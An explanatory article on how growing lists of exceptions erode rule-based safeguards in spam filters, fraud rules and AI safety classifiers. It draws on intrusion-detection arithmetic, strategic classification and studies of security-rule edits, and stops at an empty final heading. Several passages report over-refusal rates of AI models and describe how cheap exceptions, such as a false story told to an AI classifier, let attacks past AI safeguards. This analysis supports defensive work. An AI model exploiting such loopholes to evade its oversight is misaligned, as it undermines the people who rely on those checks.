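# How growing lists of exceptions erode rule-based AI safeguards over time

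## What exceptions are and why safeguards need them

A rule-based safeguard blocks, flags or refuses whatever matches written conditions. Ordinary software can apply the conditions, and so can an AI model that reads them. Email providers use such safeguards against spam, payment companies use them against card fraud, and AI companies use them against requests for dangerous help. All of them also stop some legitimate activity, and the people who run them usually respond by writing an exception, a condition under which the rule does not apply. A safeguard that has run for years may have a long list of exceptions, and an attacker who meets any one of them gets past the rule.

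### Three examples

A spam filter delivers each incoming message, moves it to the junk folder or quarantines it. Users can overrule the filter. In Microsoft's mail service, for example, messages from anyone on a user's Safe Senders list skip content filtering and go to the inbox. This is an allowlist, a list of the senders, files, sites, commands or users that a safeguard lets through.

Fraud rules look more like formulas. *Fraud prevention rules*, the payment company Stripe's guide for merchants, describes each rule as an action, the word "if", and a test on some attribute of the payment. A shop can block every payment from outside its country, or have a person review every prepaid-card payment over $1,000. The shop's rules and their exceptions make up its rule set.

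In the third example, the rule is written in ordinary prose. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an AI classifier that takes a written policy and a piece of content, and judges whether the content breaks the policy. The policy can be very short. A sample in Triton AI's developer guide, *Safety and security*, prohibits only requests for credentials or secret keys. Older classifiers are trained on thousands of labelled examples, without the policy behind the labels, so they must be retrained when the policy changes. With the newer kind, a developer edits the text, so an exception to an AI safeguard is about as easy to write as an exception to a spam filter.

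### Two kinds of error

A safeguard produces a false positive when it blocks or flags legitimate activity, and a false negative when it lets harmful activity through. The false-positive rate is the share of all legitimate activity that the safeguard blocks or flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of all harmful activity that it lets through.

Lowering either a safeguard's false-positive rate or its miss rate tends to raise the other. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports both rates for a classifier that decides whether the company's coding agent can act without asking the user. A fast first stage, told to block when in doubt, stopped 8.5% of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real ones and missed 6.6% of dangerous actions. When a slower second stage reviewed the actions the first had flagged, the false-positive rate fell to 0.4% and the miss rate rose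 to 17%. The miss rates are rough because Anthropic had only 52 real dangerous actions to test on.

When an AI model itself refuses a harmless request, the false positive is called over-refusal. Its rate varies widely between models and subjects. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked models to screen biological sequences for hazards. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 37.6% of the benign sequences and 82.8% of the toxins, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6% and 76.4%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of either. An average can also hide a badly affected group of users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) found that one earlier set of classifiers wrongly blocked 1.5% of general chemistry questions and 26% of expert-level ones, and experts are the people most likely to ask for an exception.

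### Why most alarms are false

Even a small false-positive rate produces a large pile of false alarms when the harm is rare. Suppose that a system handles 100,000 events a day and one of them is an attack. A rule detects 99% of attacks and goes off wrongly on 1% of harmless events. The 99,999 harmless events then produce about 1,000 false alarms a day, and the attack produces 0.99 of an alarm on average. That is about 1,000 false alarms for each true one:

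chance that an alarm is an attack = 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 1,000) ≈ 0.1%

Better detection hardly helps, because catching every attack would only raise the detection rate from 0.99 to 1. The false-positive rate matters much more. For half the alarms to be real, the rule could wrongly flag only about one harmless event in 100,000.

The argument comes from *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999). The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is. Axelsson imagined a small computer network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves ten records. With perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, about two thirds of alarms would be real. With 70% detection, the share would still be 58%. But if the false-alarm rate rose to one in 1,000,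 only about 2% of alarms would be real, even with perfect detection. Axelsson expected that a security officer who received mostly false alarms would learn to ignore every alarm, even when there was time to check them all.

Axelsson acknowledged that his frequencies were assumptions, but later measurements look similar. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026), a study of nine years of edits to security rules, cites one security operations centre (an office where staff watch for attacks) that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% were true attacks. A survey, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), still counts the base-rate problem among the main causes of alert fatigue.

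In 49% of the alerts at that centre, the rule had matched exactly what it described, but the activity turned out to have a good business reason. More accurate matching would not remove these alerts, so someone has to write exceptions for the known activity that the rule should ignore.

The arithmetic applies to AI safeguards wherever harmful requests are rare, and false alarms can accumulate for AI agents because a safeguard may check them at every step. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines false-alarm risk as the chance that a monitor raises an alarm at any point in a safe sequence. At the 0.4% rate from Anthropic's classifier, an agent that performs 100 harmless actions has about a one in three chance of at least one wrongful block, assuming the errors are independent. Anthropic reduces the disruption by returning the refusal to the agent, which can try another way, so a false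 positive usually leads to a retry instead of ending the session.

### Why an exception is the cheap repair

Whoever runs a noisy rule has four other repairs available, and Dhananjeyan and Kumaran explain why each is unattractive:

- Remove the cause. If a backup program keeps setting off the rule, the organisation could stop using it, but the person who maintains the rule rarely has the authority to decide that.
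- Rewrite the rule more precisely. This is expensive and requires fresh testing. Often it is impossible, because the log contains nothing that separates the harmless case from the harmful one.
- Lower the rule's priority. The same number of alarms arrives, with a less urgent label.
- Delete the rule. The noise stops, and so does the detection.

An exception for the backup program takes minutes to add, resolves the complaint and leaves the rest of the rule in force. On its own, the decision is hard to fault, and Dhananjeyan and Kumaran do not criticize it.

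The comparison is slightly different for AI safeguards, because a rewrite can mean a better model. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that larger classifiers generally made fewer false positives on chemistry questions at the same level of robustness to attack. This fix needs no exception, but it requires a new training run, whereas a policy writer can add a sentence the same afternoon.

### The forms an exception takes

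Elastic, a security software company, defines exceptions as the conditions that determine when a rule should not generate an alert. People write them in several ways, some of which do not look like exceptions. The rules in this table are invented.

| Form | Rule before | Rule after |
|---|---|---|
| A "not" clause | Block card payments over $500 from new customers. | Block card payments over $500 from new customers and not for hotel bookings. |
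| One more value on an existing list | Flag any program that copies over 1,000 files an hour, except BackupOne and SyncBox. | Flag any program that copies over 1,000 files an hour, except BackupOne, SyncBox and PhotoMove. |
| An allowlisted sender | Send to junk any message that links to a website less than a week old. | Send to junk any message that links to a website less than a week old, but deliver everything from the town library. |
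| A raised threshold | Block payments with a fraud score of 70 or more. | Block payments with a fraud score of 80 or more. |
| An "unless" sentence in a policy | Refuse to explain how to open a lock without its key. | Refuse to explain how to open a lock without its key, unless the lock belongs to the user. |
| A standing permission for an AI agent | Ask the user before running any command. | Ask the user before running any command except the one that starts the project's tests. |

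Each exception narrows the rule, so the rule catches less than before. How much less depends on the exception's breadth, the amount of activity it lets through.

An exception can be broader than the reason for it. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran reproduce a December 2022 edit to a rule that flags the deletion of important scheduled tasks on Windows computers. Upgrades of Microsoft's antivirus program kept setting off the rule, so the maintainer added a "not" clause. The clause excludes deletions by any machine account, as opposed to a person's account, of any task on the rule's list, including tasks unrelated to the antivirus program. Stripe publishes a fraud rule that blocks riskier payments over $25 that lack an extra identity check, with several "not" clauses that leave out recurring charges and certain digital wallets. An exemption is an exception for a whole class of people, accounts or transactions,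 such as the payments that European law excuses from strong customer authentication.

An exception is easiest to overlook when it is an extra value on a list. In another November 2021 edit that Dhananjeyan and Kumaran reproduce, a maintainer added a fourth program to the list of three that a password-theft rule ignores. The one-line edit changed neither the rule's logic nor the "last modified" date in the file. Elastic's software lets many rules share one exception list, so a single addition can affect all of them.

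Sender allowlists are simple and often very broad. Microsoft advises customers against using them to bypass its spam filter because they can let harmful mail through. Customers who must use one should do so temporarily, since the filter may improve and make it unnecessary. Microsoft's *Create safe sender lists in EOP* explains that the service still quarantines malware and high-confidence phishing, regardless of the customer's safe-sender list.

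Raising a threshold has the same effect as writing an exception for every payment that scores between the old limit and the new one. Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* explains how merchants can set their own threshold and test it on past payments before applying it. Whether raising or lowering a threshold loosens the safeguard depends on what the score measures. The monitors in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* trigger an alarm when a safety score falls below the threshold, so lowering it lets more through.

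Prose policies often contain exceptions from the start. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an openly available safety classifier whose policy pairs each prohibition with a "harmless boundary" that names closely related legitimate uses. The boundary is narrow for chemical and biological weapons and broad for drugs and fraud. Users can also add exceptions later. Anthropic's instructions for auto mode, the classifier with the 0.4% false-positive rate, recommend adding a plain-English "allow" entry when the classifier repeatedly flags a routine pattern. The entry can override what Anthropic calls soft blocks, but not hard blocks.

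A user can create a standing permission with a single keystroke. When Anthropic's coding agent asks to run a command, the user can answer "Yes, and don't ask again". According to Anthropic, that answer saves a rule that applies to all later sessions in the same code repository. The software checks prohibitions first, so a saved permission cannot override them and only stops the agent from asking. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed 21 agent systems and concluded that "always allow" clicks keep widening what an agent may do, with no principled mechanism for narrowing it again.

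### Three separate claims

The worry about exceptions consists of three claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

One claim is that exceptions accumulate because people add them faster than they withdraw them. Version histories can show whether this is true if someone counts both additions and withdrawals and adjusts for growth in the number of rules.

Another claim is that attackers use exceptions. Whether they do depends partly on what they must do or have to satisfy one. Some exceptions require a privilege that few attackers have, and others require almost nothing. Even an exception that is easy to satisfy may go unused for years, so the claim needs evidence from incidents, fraud figures or tests, not just a long list of exceptions.

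The last claim, that the safeguard ends up weaker on balance, is the hardest to test because it requires a comparison with how the rule would have worked in practice without exceptions, when real people had to answer the alarms. It isn't enough to show that the rule catches less in theory with exceptions than without them.

In the earlier example, the rule produces about 1,000 false alarms a day. If the staff have time to check only 100 alarms a day, picked at random, they will find about 10% of attacks. Suppose an exception removes 950 of the false alarms but also covers 5% of attacks. The staff can then check every remaining alarm, and they find about 94% of attacks. If attackers learn of the exception and half of all attacks come to fit it, the staff still find about 50%. The rule would do worse with the exception than without it only if the exception covered more than about 90% of attacks.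 Real numbers may be much less favorable, but the example shows that a safeguard can work better with exceptions than without them.

This gain depends on staff having too little time. An exception to a classifier that blocks requests without human review saves no staff time and can only let more requests through. It benefits legitimate users, but it improves security only if those users would otherwise have turned the safeguard off or stopped paying attention to it. There is some evidence that users do this. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* states that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts, but this does not prove carelessness, because most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found automatic approval to be a factor in 80 of the 290 reports it analysed. Some of the users in those 80 reports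 had switched off every prompt because the alternative was to answer hundreds in a session. A few narrow standing permissions would have protected them better.

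## Theory: why exceptions pile up and when they become loopholes

Exceptions pile up mainly because a safeguard's operators hear about the harmless things it blocks sooner and more reliably than the harmful things it lets through. When a fraud rule blocks a legitimate customer's payment, the customer finds out at once and complains. If the same rule lets a stolen card through, the shop may not find out until the cardholder disputes the charge weeks later. An AI company may never find out that its model helped with something harmful.

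### How uneven feedback builds a list

The invented rule about programs that copy over 1,000 files an hour shows how a list of exceptions can grow:

1. The rule flags a photo-backup program. An employee loses an afternoon's work and complains, and the complaint names the program and the time.
2. The maintainer adds the program to the rule's exceptions. The complaints stop the same day, so the repair looks like a success.
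3. From then on, nothing that matches the exception sets off an alert, including a thief's program that happens to match it. An alert would have been the usual reason to look at the exception again.
4. The company stops using the photo program. The exception stays, because an unused exception annoys nobody.

Adding an exception also takes much less work than removing one. In the mature security rules that Dhananjeyan and Kumaran describe, a maintainer can add an exception by writing one new block of text, without changing the rest of the rule. To remove it, someone must find out what it was for, whether the reason still holds, and whether anything now depends on it. Nobody is responsible for doing this later, although someone is responsible for stopping the unwanted alerts that lead to exceptions.

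Lawmakers face a similar bias. Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, explains that people may overrate a new measure if its benefits come quickly, are easy to count and go to identifiable people, while its costs fall on people who are unaware of them. The measure's backers may also play a leading part in judging its results, as the maintainer who wrote an exception often does.

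Volokh notes that the bias runs the other way when the harms are easier to see, and spam may be such a case. Recipients see missed spam in their inbox, but they may rarely open the junk folder where the filter puts legitimate messages by mistake. Feedback alone might therefore make spam filters stricter.

But the two errors also differ in cost. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, gave their spam filter one point for each correct decision, took away one for each missed spam message, and took away 10, 100 or 1,000 for each legitimate message it blocked. With a penalty of 10, the filter should block a message only if the odds that it is spam exceed

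(1 + 10) ÷ (1 + 1) = 5.5 to 1

With a penalty of 1,000 for blocking a legitimate message, the filter should block a message only if the odds that it is spam exceed about 500 to 1. In one test, raising the penalty from 10 to 1,000 let through one more of the 2,412 legitimate messages and 71 more of the 481 spam messages. An operator who knew about every error could still have good reason to loosen the filter.

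Even with uneven feedback, a list of exceptions does not have to grow forever. Suppose that maintainers add 10 exceptions a year and remove a fixed share of the existing list. If they remove half each year, the list levels off at 20. If they remove 5%, it levels off at 200, but after ten years it holds about 80, compared with 100 if they had removed none. Someone with a decade of records could see that removal is slow, but could hardly tell whether the list will level off at 200 or keep growing.

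### The cheapest way in

An exception's cost of entry is what an attacker must do or hold to satisfy it. Suppose that a rule has *n* exceptions. Each is worth some amount *b* to legitimate users and costs an attacker some amount *c* to enter, and a successful attack is worth *g*. Then:

benefit to legitimate users = b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ

attacker's cost = the smallest of c₁, c₂, …, cₙ

The attacker enters if the smallest cost is less than *g*. Another exception can add to the benefit, but it can never raise that minimum. If anyone can meet one of the exceptions, writing the others carefully gives no protection.

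Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) analyse this choice as a game in *Strategic Classification*. One player, the Jury, publishes a classifier, and the other, the Contestant, can then alter its input. The Contestant receives +1 if accepted and −1 if rejected, minus a deduction for any alteration. A Contestant who would otherwise be rejected therefore makes the acceptable alteration with the smallest deduction, provided that deduction is less than 2, and otherwise changes nothing.

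Call an exception cheap if it costs the attacker less than the attack is worth. If each exception has a 5% chance of being cheap, independently of the others, then

chance that at least one is cheap = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

This gives 23% for 5 exceptions, 64% for 20 and 92% for 50. Early exceptions add the most risk. The first adds five percentage points and the fiftieth adds only 0.4, because by then the rule probably already has an exception that is easy to exploit. A reviewer who removes four of five such exceptions does little to stop an attacker who can find the fifth.

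The 5% figure is only illustrative, and it is far too low for some exceptions. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found that a program with no special privileges could satisfy 64.1% of exceptions that name a file or folder, while 33.0% required privileges. At 64%, a list of two exceptions has an 87% chance of including at least one that such a program could satisfy. Their figure covers one kind of exception in one public collection of security rules, and an attacker who gets past a rule may still face other defences.

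The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because a maintainer who writes one loose exception will probably write the next one the same way. Suppose half the exceptions in one rule out of ten are easy to exploit, and none in the other nine are. On average, 5% of exceptions are still easy to exploit, but a rule picked at random now has only about a 10% chance of containing one, whether it has 5 exceptions or 50. Attackers who can choose which rule to target make up much of the difference. If ten such rules each guard a different route to the same goal, the chance that at least one route is open is about 65%.

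There is some evidence that exceptions cluster. The rules that Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied had an average of 0.7 narrowing edits each, but at least half had none and one had 32. If the same number of edits had been spread across the rules at random, the most heavily edited rule would probably have had about five. These counts don't show whether the easy exceptions are the ones that cluster.

Organisations also copy one another's exceptions. Many commercial and open security products draw on SigmaHQ, the collection in that study, so an exception written for one program can reach organisations that have never used that program. These organisations then share the same gap, and an attacker who finds it once can use it against many of them.

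For AI safeguards, the independence assumption may be even weaker. The same model usually applies all of a policy's exceptions, so a false story that satisfies one may satisfy several. Telling such a story takes almost no effort unless something outside the conversation checks it.

### Why past attacks are a poor test

An operator can try out an exception on old records, much as Stripe's merchants can try a new threshold on past payments. The trial counts the past attacks that happen to fit the exception, but those attackers had no reason to fit it. Suppose that 1% of past attacks do, and that the rule would catch everything else. The trial then predicts that 1% of attacks will get through. If 30% of the remaining attackers learn of the exception and can afford to meet it, the true figure is about 31%:

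0.01 + 0.99 × 0.30 ≈ 0.31

Dalvi and colleagues measured a gap of this kind. They trained a standard spam filter on messages from a linguistics mailing list and tested it on unaltered mail. Then they calculated how a spammer who knew the filter would alter each message within a set limit, such as 20 added words. They also built a second filter designed to account for these alterations. The table gives the results for 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages, with the penalty for blocking a legitimate message set at 10.

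| What the spammer could do | Standard filter: spam missed | Standard filter: legitimate mail blocked | Second filter: spam missed | Second filter: legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | 2 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Add words, at a fixed price per word | 481 | 2 | 93 | 0 |
| Add words, at a price per letter | 477 | 2 | 94 | 0 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 408 | 2 | 164 | 1 |

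The standard filter went from missing a fifth of the spam to missing all of it, and blocked the same two legitimate messages throughout. An operator who judged the filter by complaints about blocked mail would not have noticed the decline.

Real spammers would probably do worse than this, because the experiment gave each side full knowledge of the other, which Dalvi and colleagues consider unlikely in practice. The filter also had no exceptions. The spammer had to outweigh the evidence of many words, whereas an exception can let a message through if it meets a single condition. When both sides adapted over repeated rounds of the first word-adding scenario, they never reached a stable result, and the second filter's score alternated between two levels.

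Keeping exceptions secret helps for a while, but Hardt and colleagues do not regard secrecy as a robust solution, because details leak and outsiders can often work out a classifier from its decisions. They look for classifiers that still work when everyone knows them. Whether a classifier can do this depends on how hard each attribute is to fake.

In one of their examples, a school knows that pupils from homes with many books tend to do well. If it starts to count books at admission, parents can fill the attic with books nobody reads. Suppose the school wants families who would own at least 50 books anyway, and any family will buy up to 20 more to get in. The school can then require 70 books, which only families who started with at least 50 can reach. Its decisions are accurate again, but some honest families must buy 20 books they do not need.

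Hardt and colleagues prove that a computer can efficiently find a near-optimal classifier of this sort for a broad class of effort measures. In the simplest version, the effort assigned to each position does not depend on where the contestant started. For arbitrary effort measures, they prove that the problem is computationally hard. They tested the approach on 7,076 posts from Apontador, a Brazilian review site, half of them spam. They assumed that some attributes, such as a spammer's number of followers, were ten times as hard to change as the number of words in a post. The resulting classifier beat a standard one even when spammers gamed it only a little and the assumptions about effort were partly wrong.

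The theory therefore supports exceptions that depend on something an attacker would find hard to obtain. But honest users have to obtain it too, and they may find it harder. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) finds that the near-optimal result no longer holds when meeting a requirement is harder for some groups than for others. For example, an AI company that opens an exception to anyone with a university email address may shut out an independent researcher and admit a criminal with a stolen account.

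### Is a new exception a new rule?

Legal philosophers disagree about whether adding an exception changes the rule. In "Exceptions" (University of Chicago Law Review, 1991), Frederick Schauer argued that there is "no difference between adding an exception to a rule and simply ...". Finkelstein quotes and disputes this passage in *When the Rule Swallows the Exception* (2000).

Finkelstein argues that a true exception stands outside the rule and leaves it intact. In her example, a sign forbids entry "unless authorized personnel", and the words about personnel are part of the rule. A doctor who runs in to treat someone having a heart attack relies on a true exception, which the sign does not mention. If every exception became part of the rule, she argues, there would be no exceptions left. Holton, in *The Exception Proves the Rule*, similarly holds that a rule can bind people even when nobody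 can list all its exceptions.

For software, Schauer's view is more useful. A program blocks whatever matches the rule and none of its exceptions, so adding one word to an exception list can change the program's behavior as much as rewriting the rule, and should be tested the same way. Finkelstein's view still helps in deciding where to put an exception. She observes that self-defence can be part of the definition of murder or a general defence that covers many offences. Similarly, a security team can put a "not" clause inside one rule or use a shared exception list. The shared list is easier to find and review, but a mistake in it can affect more rules.

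According to Finkelstein, Schauer also held that a rule can have exceptions and still be a rule, but not if the person applying it may add new ones on the spot, in light of everything that seems relevant. This distinction applies closely to AI safeguards. A classifier that checks a request against written exceptions is still applying a rule in this sense, but a model that evaluates a user's reasons and decides whether the policy's purpose really covers the case is adding exceptions on the spot, and these never appear on a list that someone could audit.

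### Slippery slopes

Exceptions can accumulate without any one causing the next. For example, ten harmless programs may set off the same rule, and each may deserve its own exception. A slippery slope requires a causal link between decisions. Volokh defines it as any situation in which one decision materially raises the chance that other people will later make a second decision that an opponent of the slope would reject. He describes several ways this can happen, and four of them fit exception lists well.

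- Small changes escape attention. People have little time for minor questions and tend to defer to whoever seems to know about them. A legal rule can move a long way through small steps even though nobody would have accepted the whole move at once.
- Unequal treatment is hard to defend. Volokh imagines a vote on public funding for private schools. A proposal that covers secular and religious schools gets 50% and fails. A proposal for secular schools alone gets 60%, and a later proposal to add religious schools also gets 60%, because some voters would rather fund both kinds than only one. A company that has exempted one backup program can expect a similar argument from a user of its competitor.
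- Fine distinctions are tiring to apply. If courts made an exception for especially serious crimes, Volokh suggests, judges would be reluctant to declare that a given crime was not serious, and the exception would spread. A reviewer who must decide which research is serious enough for special access to an AI model has the same problem.
- Beneficiaries defend what they have. People who start to use a valuable government service become a constituency for keeping and expanding it.

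Volokh adds that people still think of a rule with one or two exceptions as a rule whose exceptions are rare. Once there are many, some people conclude that the exceptions have become the rule, and they stop treating the original rule as a principle.

None of this happens automatically. Volokh says that a first step can also make the next one less likely, and that slippery slopes would be rare among fully rational people with unlimited time. In *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman similarly claim only that one step makes another more likely, which may still leave it unlikely. The rule with 32 narrowing edits could be evidence of a slippery slope or just a very noisy rule. To tell which, someone would have to compare it with equally noisy rules that started without exceptions.

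### Layering and drift

Political scientists have studied how institutions change while their founding rules stay in place. In *Beyond Continuity* (2005), Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen call one such process layering. People add new provisions to an arrangement they cannot or will not replace, and the additions may grow until they determine how the whole arrangement works. For example, a government might leave the public pension alone and create private accounts beside it that gradually attract most new savings.

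A growing exception list is mostly layering. Each addition changes what the original rule does, but the rule stays in place and nobody has to win an argument for repealing it. The motives may differ, however. Political reformers often add layers to change the institution, while maintainers usually add exceptions to keep the rule usable.

Policy drift is a different process, in which a rule's text stays the same but its effect changes because circumstances change. Jacob Hacker developed the idea in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004). He argued that American social programmes had largely survived attempts to cut them, yet protected people from a shrinking share of the risks they faced, because the programmes had not kept up with changes in work and family life. A minimum wage fixed in dollars drifts in the same way when prices rise.

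An exception can drift after it is added, even though adding it is not drift because that changes the text. An exception for all of a software company's programs covers more when the company doubles its range, and one for payments under a fixed sum covers more when customers switch to many small purchases. Neither change appears in a version history, so a count of edits can understate how much a safeguard has loosened.

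An attacker's use of an exception resembles conversion, a third process that Streeck and Thelen describe, in which people use an existing arrangement for a new purpose. The exception's text stays the same here too, and the circumstances may not change either.

### When more exceptions make a better rule

A long list of exceptions can also be a record of learning. Ripple-down rules, a method that Paul Compton and colleagues developed in Australia in the late 1980s, build an entire expert system out of exceptions. When the system draws a wrong conclusion, an expert attaches an exception to the rule that produced it. The expert must name a feature that distinguishes the new case from the one the rule was written for, which the system has stored. The exception applies only when its parent rule has applied, so it cannot affect the rest of the system. If an exception turns out to be too broad,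 an expert can correct it by attaching another exception to it. An early use of the method was interpreting laboratory tests. A system for pathology reports at a Sydney hospital grew to more than 2,000 rules in this way, and a pathologist maintained it.

The conditions there were unusually good because an expert reviewed the system's reports, which exposed errors of both kinds, and because patients' blood did not change in response to the rules. A fraud filter has neither advantage, but its maintainers could still copy the method's record-keeping by storing a case and a reason for every exception.

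Some exceptions come with wider coverage. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran describe an edit that extended a Windows security rule to an additional kind of event and excluded a harmless form of that event. The exception made the new coverage usable. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran put such edits in a separate category because counting every exception as a loss would record them as weakenings.

Without exceptions, staff may also switch off or ignore a noisy rule, which leaves no safeguard at all. Suppose this happens with probability *q* if nobody repairs the rule, and that exceptions would prevent it but let through a share *s* of the attacks the rule would otherwise catch. The exceptions improve security, on average, when *s* is less than *q*. For example, if there is a 30% chance that staff will abandon the rule, exceptions that let through 10% of those attacks are worth having. *s* should be measured after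 attackers have adapted to the exceptions, so the answer may change from year to year.

People who fear loopholes may block a useful first step because it could lead to the next one, which Volokh calls the slippery slope inefficiency. But an exception that is right in principle may still be a mistake in practice if the people or models that apply it will often misidentify who qualifies.

### What the theory predicts

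Each main part of the theory leads to a prediction that data could contradict.

| Prediction | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|
| People add exceptions faster than they remove them, after adjustment for growth in the number of rules. | Removals keep pace, or all of the growth comes from new rules. |
| Lists grow fastest where missed harm is hardest to see. | Lists grow just as fast where every miss produces a prompt and visible loss. |
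| Removals come in batches, after incidents, audits or rewrites. | Maintainers steadily remove exceptions soon after the original reason has gone. |
| Attacks concentrate in the exceptions that are cheapest to enter, and move to the next cheapest when one closes. | Attackers use cheap and costly exceptions equally, or give up when one closes. |
| Against attackers who can adapt, a safeguard with cheap exceptions does much worse than a test on past attacks suggests. | The two results stay close for years, although attackers know about the exceptions. |
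| If there is a slippery slope, a rule's first exception makes a second more likely. | Equally noisy rules gain exceptions at the same rate, whether or not they already have one. |
| Staff abandon very noisy rules more often when they cannot add exceptions. | Staff keep such rules switched on and continue to answer their alarms. |

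## What nine years of edits to security rules show

Analysts judge detection rules mainly by how many alerts and false alerts they produce. For *Alert Alchemy*, Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues (2023) interviewed 17 professionals at nine organisations who write or change the rules that look for attacks in network traffic. All 17 considered how many alerts a rule produces, and 16 considered how many are false. Only three named missed attacks as a main concern, and one of those three worked in incident response, which deals with the consequences of such attacks. The organisations had almost no way to learn which attacks they had missed. One organisation tested new rules on its biggest customers' traffic and took the absence of alerts as a sign that a rule was well written.

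For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 people at seven security operations centres. The 99% is one analyst's estimate, and most of those false positives are "benign triggers", where a rule correctly matches legitimate activity. One customer sold a product called a drop table, and every sale set off a rule that looks for "drop table" because it is also a database command. Staff periodically reviewed their alarms to tune out the false ones, sometimes with the customer.

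Staff sometimes tune rules without writing exceptions. Vermeer and colleagues concluded that writing an exception for every corner case would take too much effort. When a rule comes from an outside supplier, the next update undoes any local edit, so staff who want less noise usually have to switch the whole rule off. This fits the prediction that people abandon noisy rules more often when they cannot add exceptions, although the interviews provide no counts. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran cite the same interviews as evidence that analysts add exceptions routinely and rarely revisit them. That overstates what the interviews established, and the record of what maintainers did is better evidence.

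### How often rules change, and in which direction

Organisations rarely publish the rules they use to find signs of attack in computer logs, because the rules reveal what an organisation can and cannot detect. But two large collections are public. Practitioners from many organisations contribute to Sigma, and the software company Splunk maintains Security Content. *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (Long and Evans, 2026) traces nine years of edits to 6,859 rules, 4,204 from Sigma and 2,655 from Security Content.

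Comparing versions word by word would have been misleading, because maintainers often reorder or reformat a rule without changing what it catches. Long and Evans used four steps instead:

1. Translate the Sigma rules into Splunk's search language, so that all the rules have the same form.
2. Keep the conditions that decide which log records match, and discard the instructions for summarising and displaying results.
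3. Arrange the conditions as a tree, with "and", "or" and "not" at the branching points. Two versions that list the same conditions in a different order produce the same tree.
4. Match each condition in the old tree with its counterpart in the new one, starting with conditions that appear only once in each. Whatever remains unmatched is an addition or a removal.

Only 9% of the 146,566 steps from one version to the next changed a rule's logic, but 56% of the rules in each collection changed at least once. Rules that changed typically did so twice. Among rules with at least three years of history, 30% in Sigma and 32% in Splunk's collection changed more than two years after their creation.

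Long and Evans had OpenAI's GPT-5 read each pair of versions and infer why maintainers made these changes.

| Inferred reason for the change | Sigma | Splunk |
|---|---|---|
| To catch more | 41.3% | 35.9% |
| To reduce false positives | 30.2% | 18.0% |
| Both at once | 12.0% | 11.4% |
| Unclear from the text | 16.5% | 34.6% |

Among rules whose logic had changed, 29.8% in Sigma and 26.2% in Splunk's collection had some edits that widened coverage and others that reduced false positives. These made up about one in six of all Sigma rules and one in seven of all Splunk rules. For example, one Splunk rule detects new administrator accounts by combining two kinds of log event. Its maintainers switched from a version that could raise an alert on either event to one that required both, then switched back. About 13 months later they tried a hybrid.

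False-positive fixes also came closer together. The median gap between two consecutive false-positive fixes to a Sigma rule was 32 days, compared with 125 days between two consecutive edits that widened coverage. In Splunk's collection, the median gaps were 110 and 187 days. Uneven feedback would produce this pattern.

The inferred reasons are less certain than the counts of edits. GPT-5 based them only on the two versions of the rule. Long and Evans checked that its answers were consistent with each other and with the tree comparison, but they did not compare the answers with the reasons maintainers gave at the time.

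### Counting exceptions

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran took the Sigma part of this data, with its 8,234 changes of logic, and asked how many of them added or withdrew exceptions. They first reran the earlier analysis and reproduced two of its main tables exactly. Then they took three counts from each version of a rule:

- *E*, the number of conditions that appear under a "not", which are the rule's exceptions
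- *V*, the number of separate values listed in those conditions
- *S*, the number of conditions that describe what the rule looks for

With Δ for the change from one version to the next, an edit counts as narrowing if

ΔS ≤ 0, and either ΔE > 0, or ΔE = 0 and ΔV > 0

An edit counts as adding exceptions if the exceptions grew, and as a withdrawal if they shrank, provided in both cases that the rule gained no new condition to look for. The test is a fixed calculation, so it always gives the same result for the same edit.

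| Verdict | Edits |
|---|---|
| Exceptions added | 1,642 |
| Exceptions withdrawn | 304 |
| Rule extended, with an exception to keep the extension usable | 73 |
| Exceptions rewritten with no net change | 354 |
| Exceptions unchanged | 5,861 |

Maintainers added exceptions 5.4 times as often as they withdrew them. The imbalance is larger when each rule is counted once, with 13 rules narrowed for every one widened. Of the 559 rules whose exceptions changed, 481 ended up narrower than they began, judged by their exceptions, while 37 ended up wider and 41 ended up where they started.

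Most rules were not involved. The 559 rules are about a quarter of the Sigma rules whose logic ever changed, and only about one in five rules in the main collection had an exception in April 2026. The 1,642 narrowing edits changed 524 rules, 86 of them five or more times.

A growing collection of rules would accumulate exceptions even if the number per rule stayed the same, so Dhananjeyan and Kumaran also divided the net number of exceptions added by the number of rules. The result rose from less than 0.1 per rule in the early years to about 0.57 in 2026. A few bulk edits don't explain the imbalance either, since additions still outnumber removals 4.9 to 1 when the 20 busiest days are excluded.

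Rules often gained exceptions long after they were created. A quarter of the narrowing edits came within 90 days of a rule's creation, but the median rule was 492 days old when it received one. Narrowing edits also rose from 3.3% of all revisions in the first half of the period to 7.9% in the second.

Of the 1,642 narrowing edits, 503 (31%) only added a value to an existing exception. One, for example, added a fourth program to the three that a password-theft rule already exempted. These edits do not change the number or arrangement of a rule's conditions, so comparing the rule's structure before and after the edit does not show that it was narrowed. Studies of any rule format that allows lists, including firewall rules, would have the same problem.

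### Why the two studies seem to disagree

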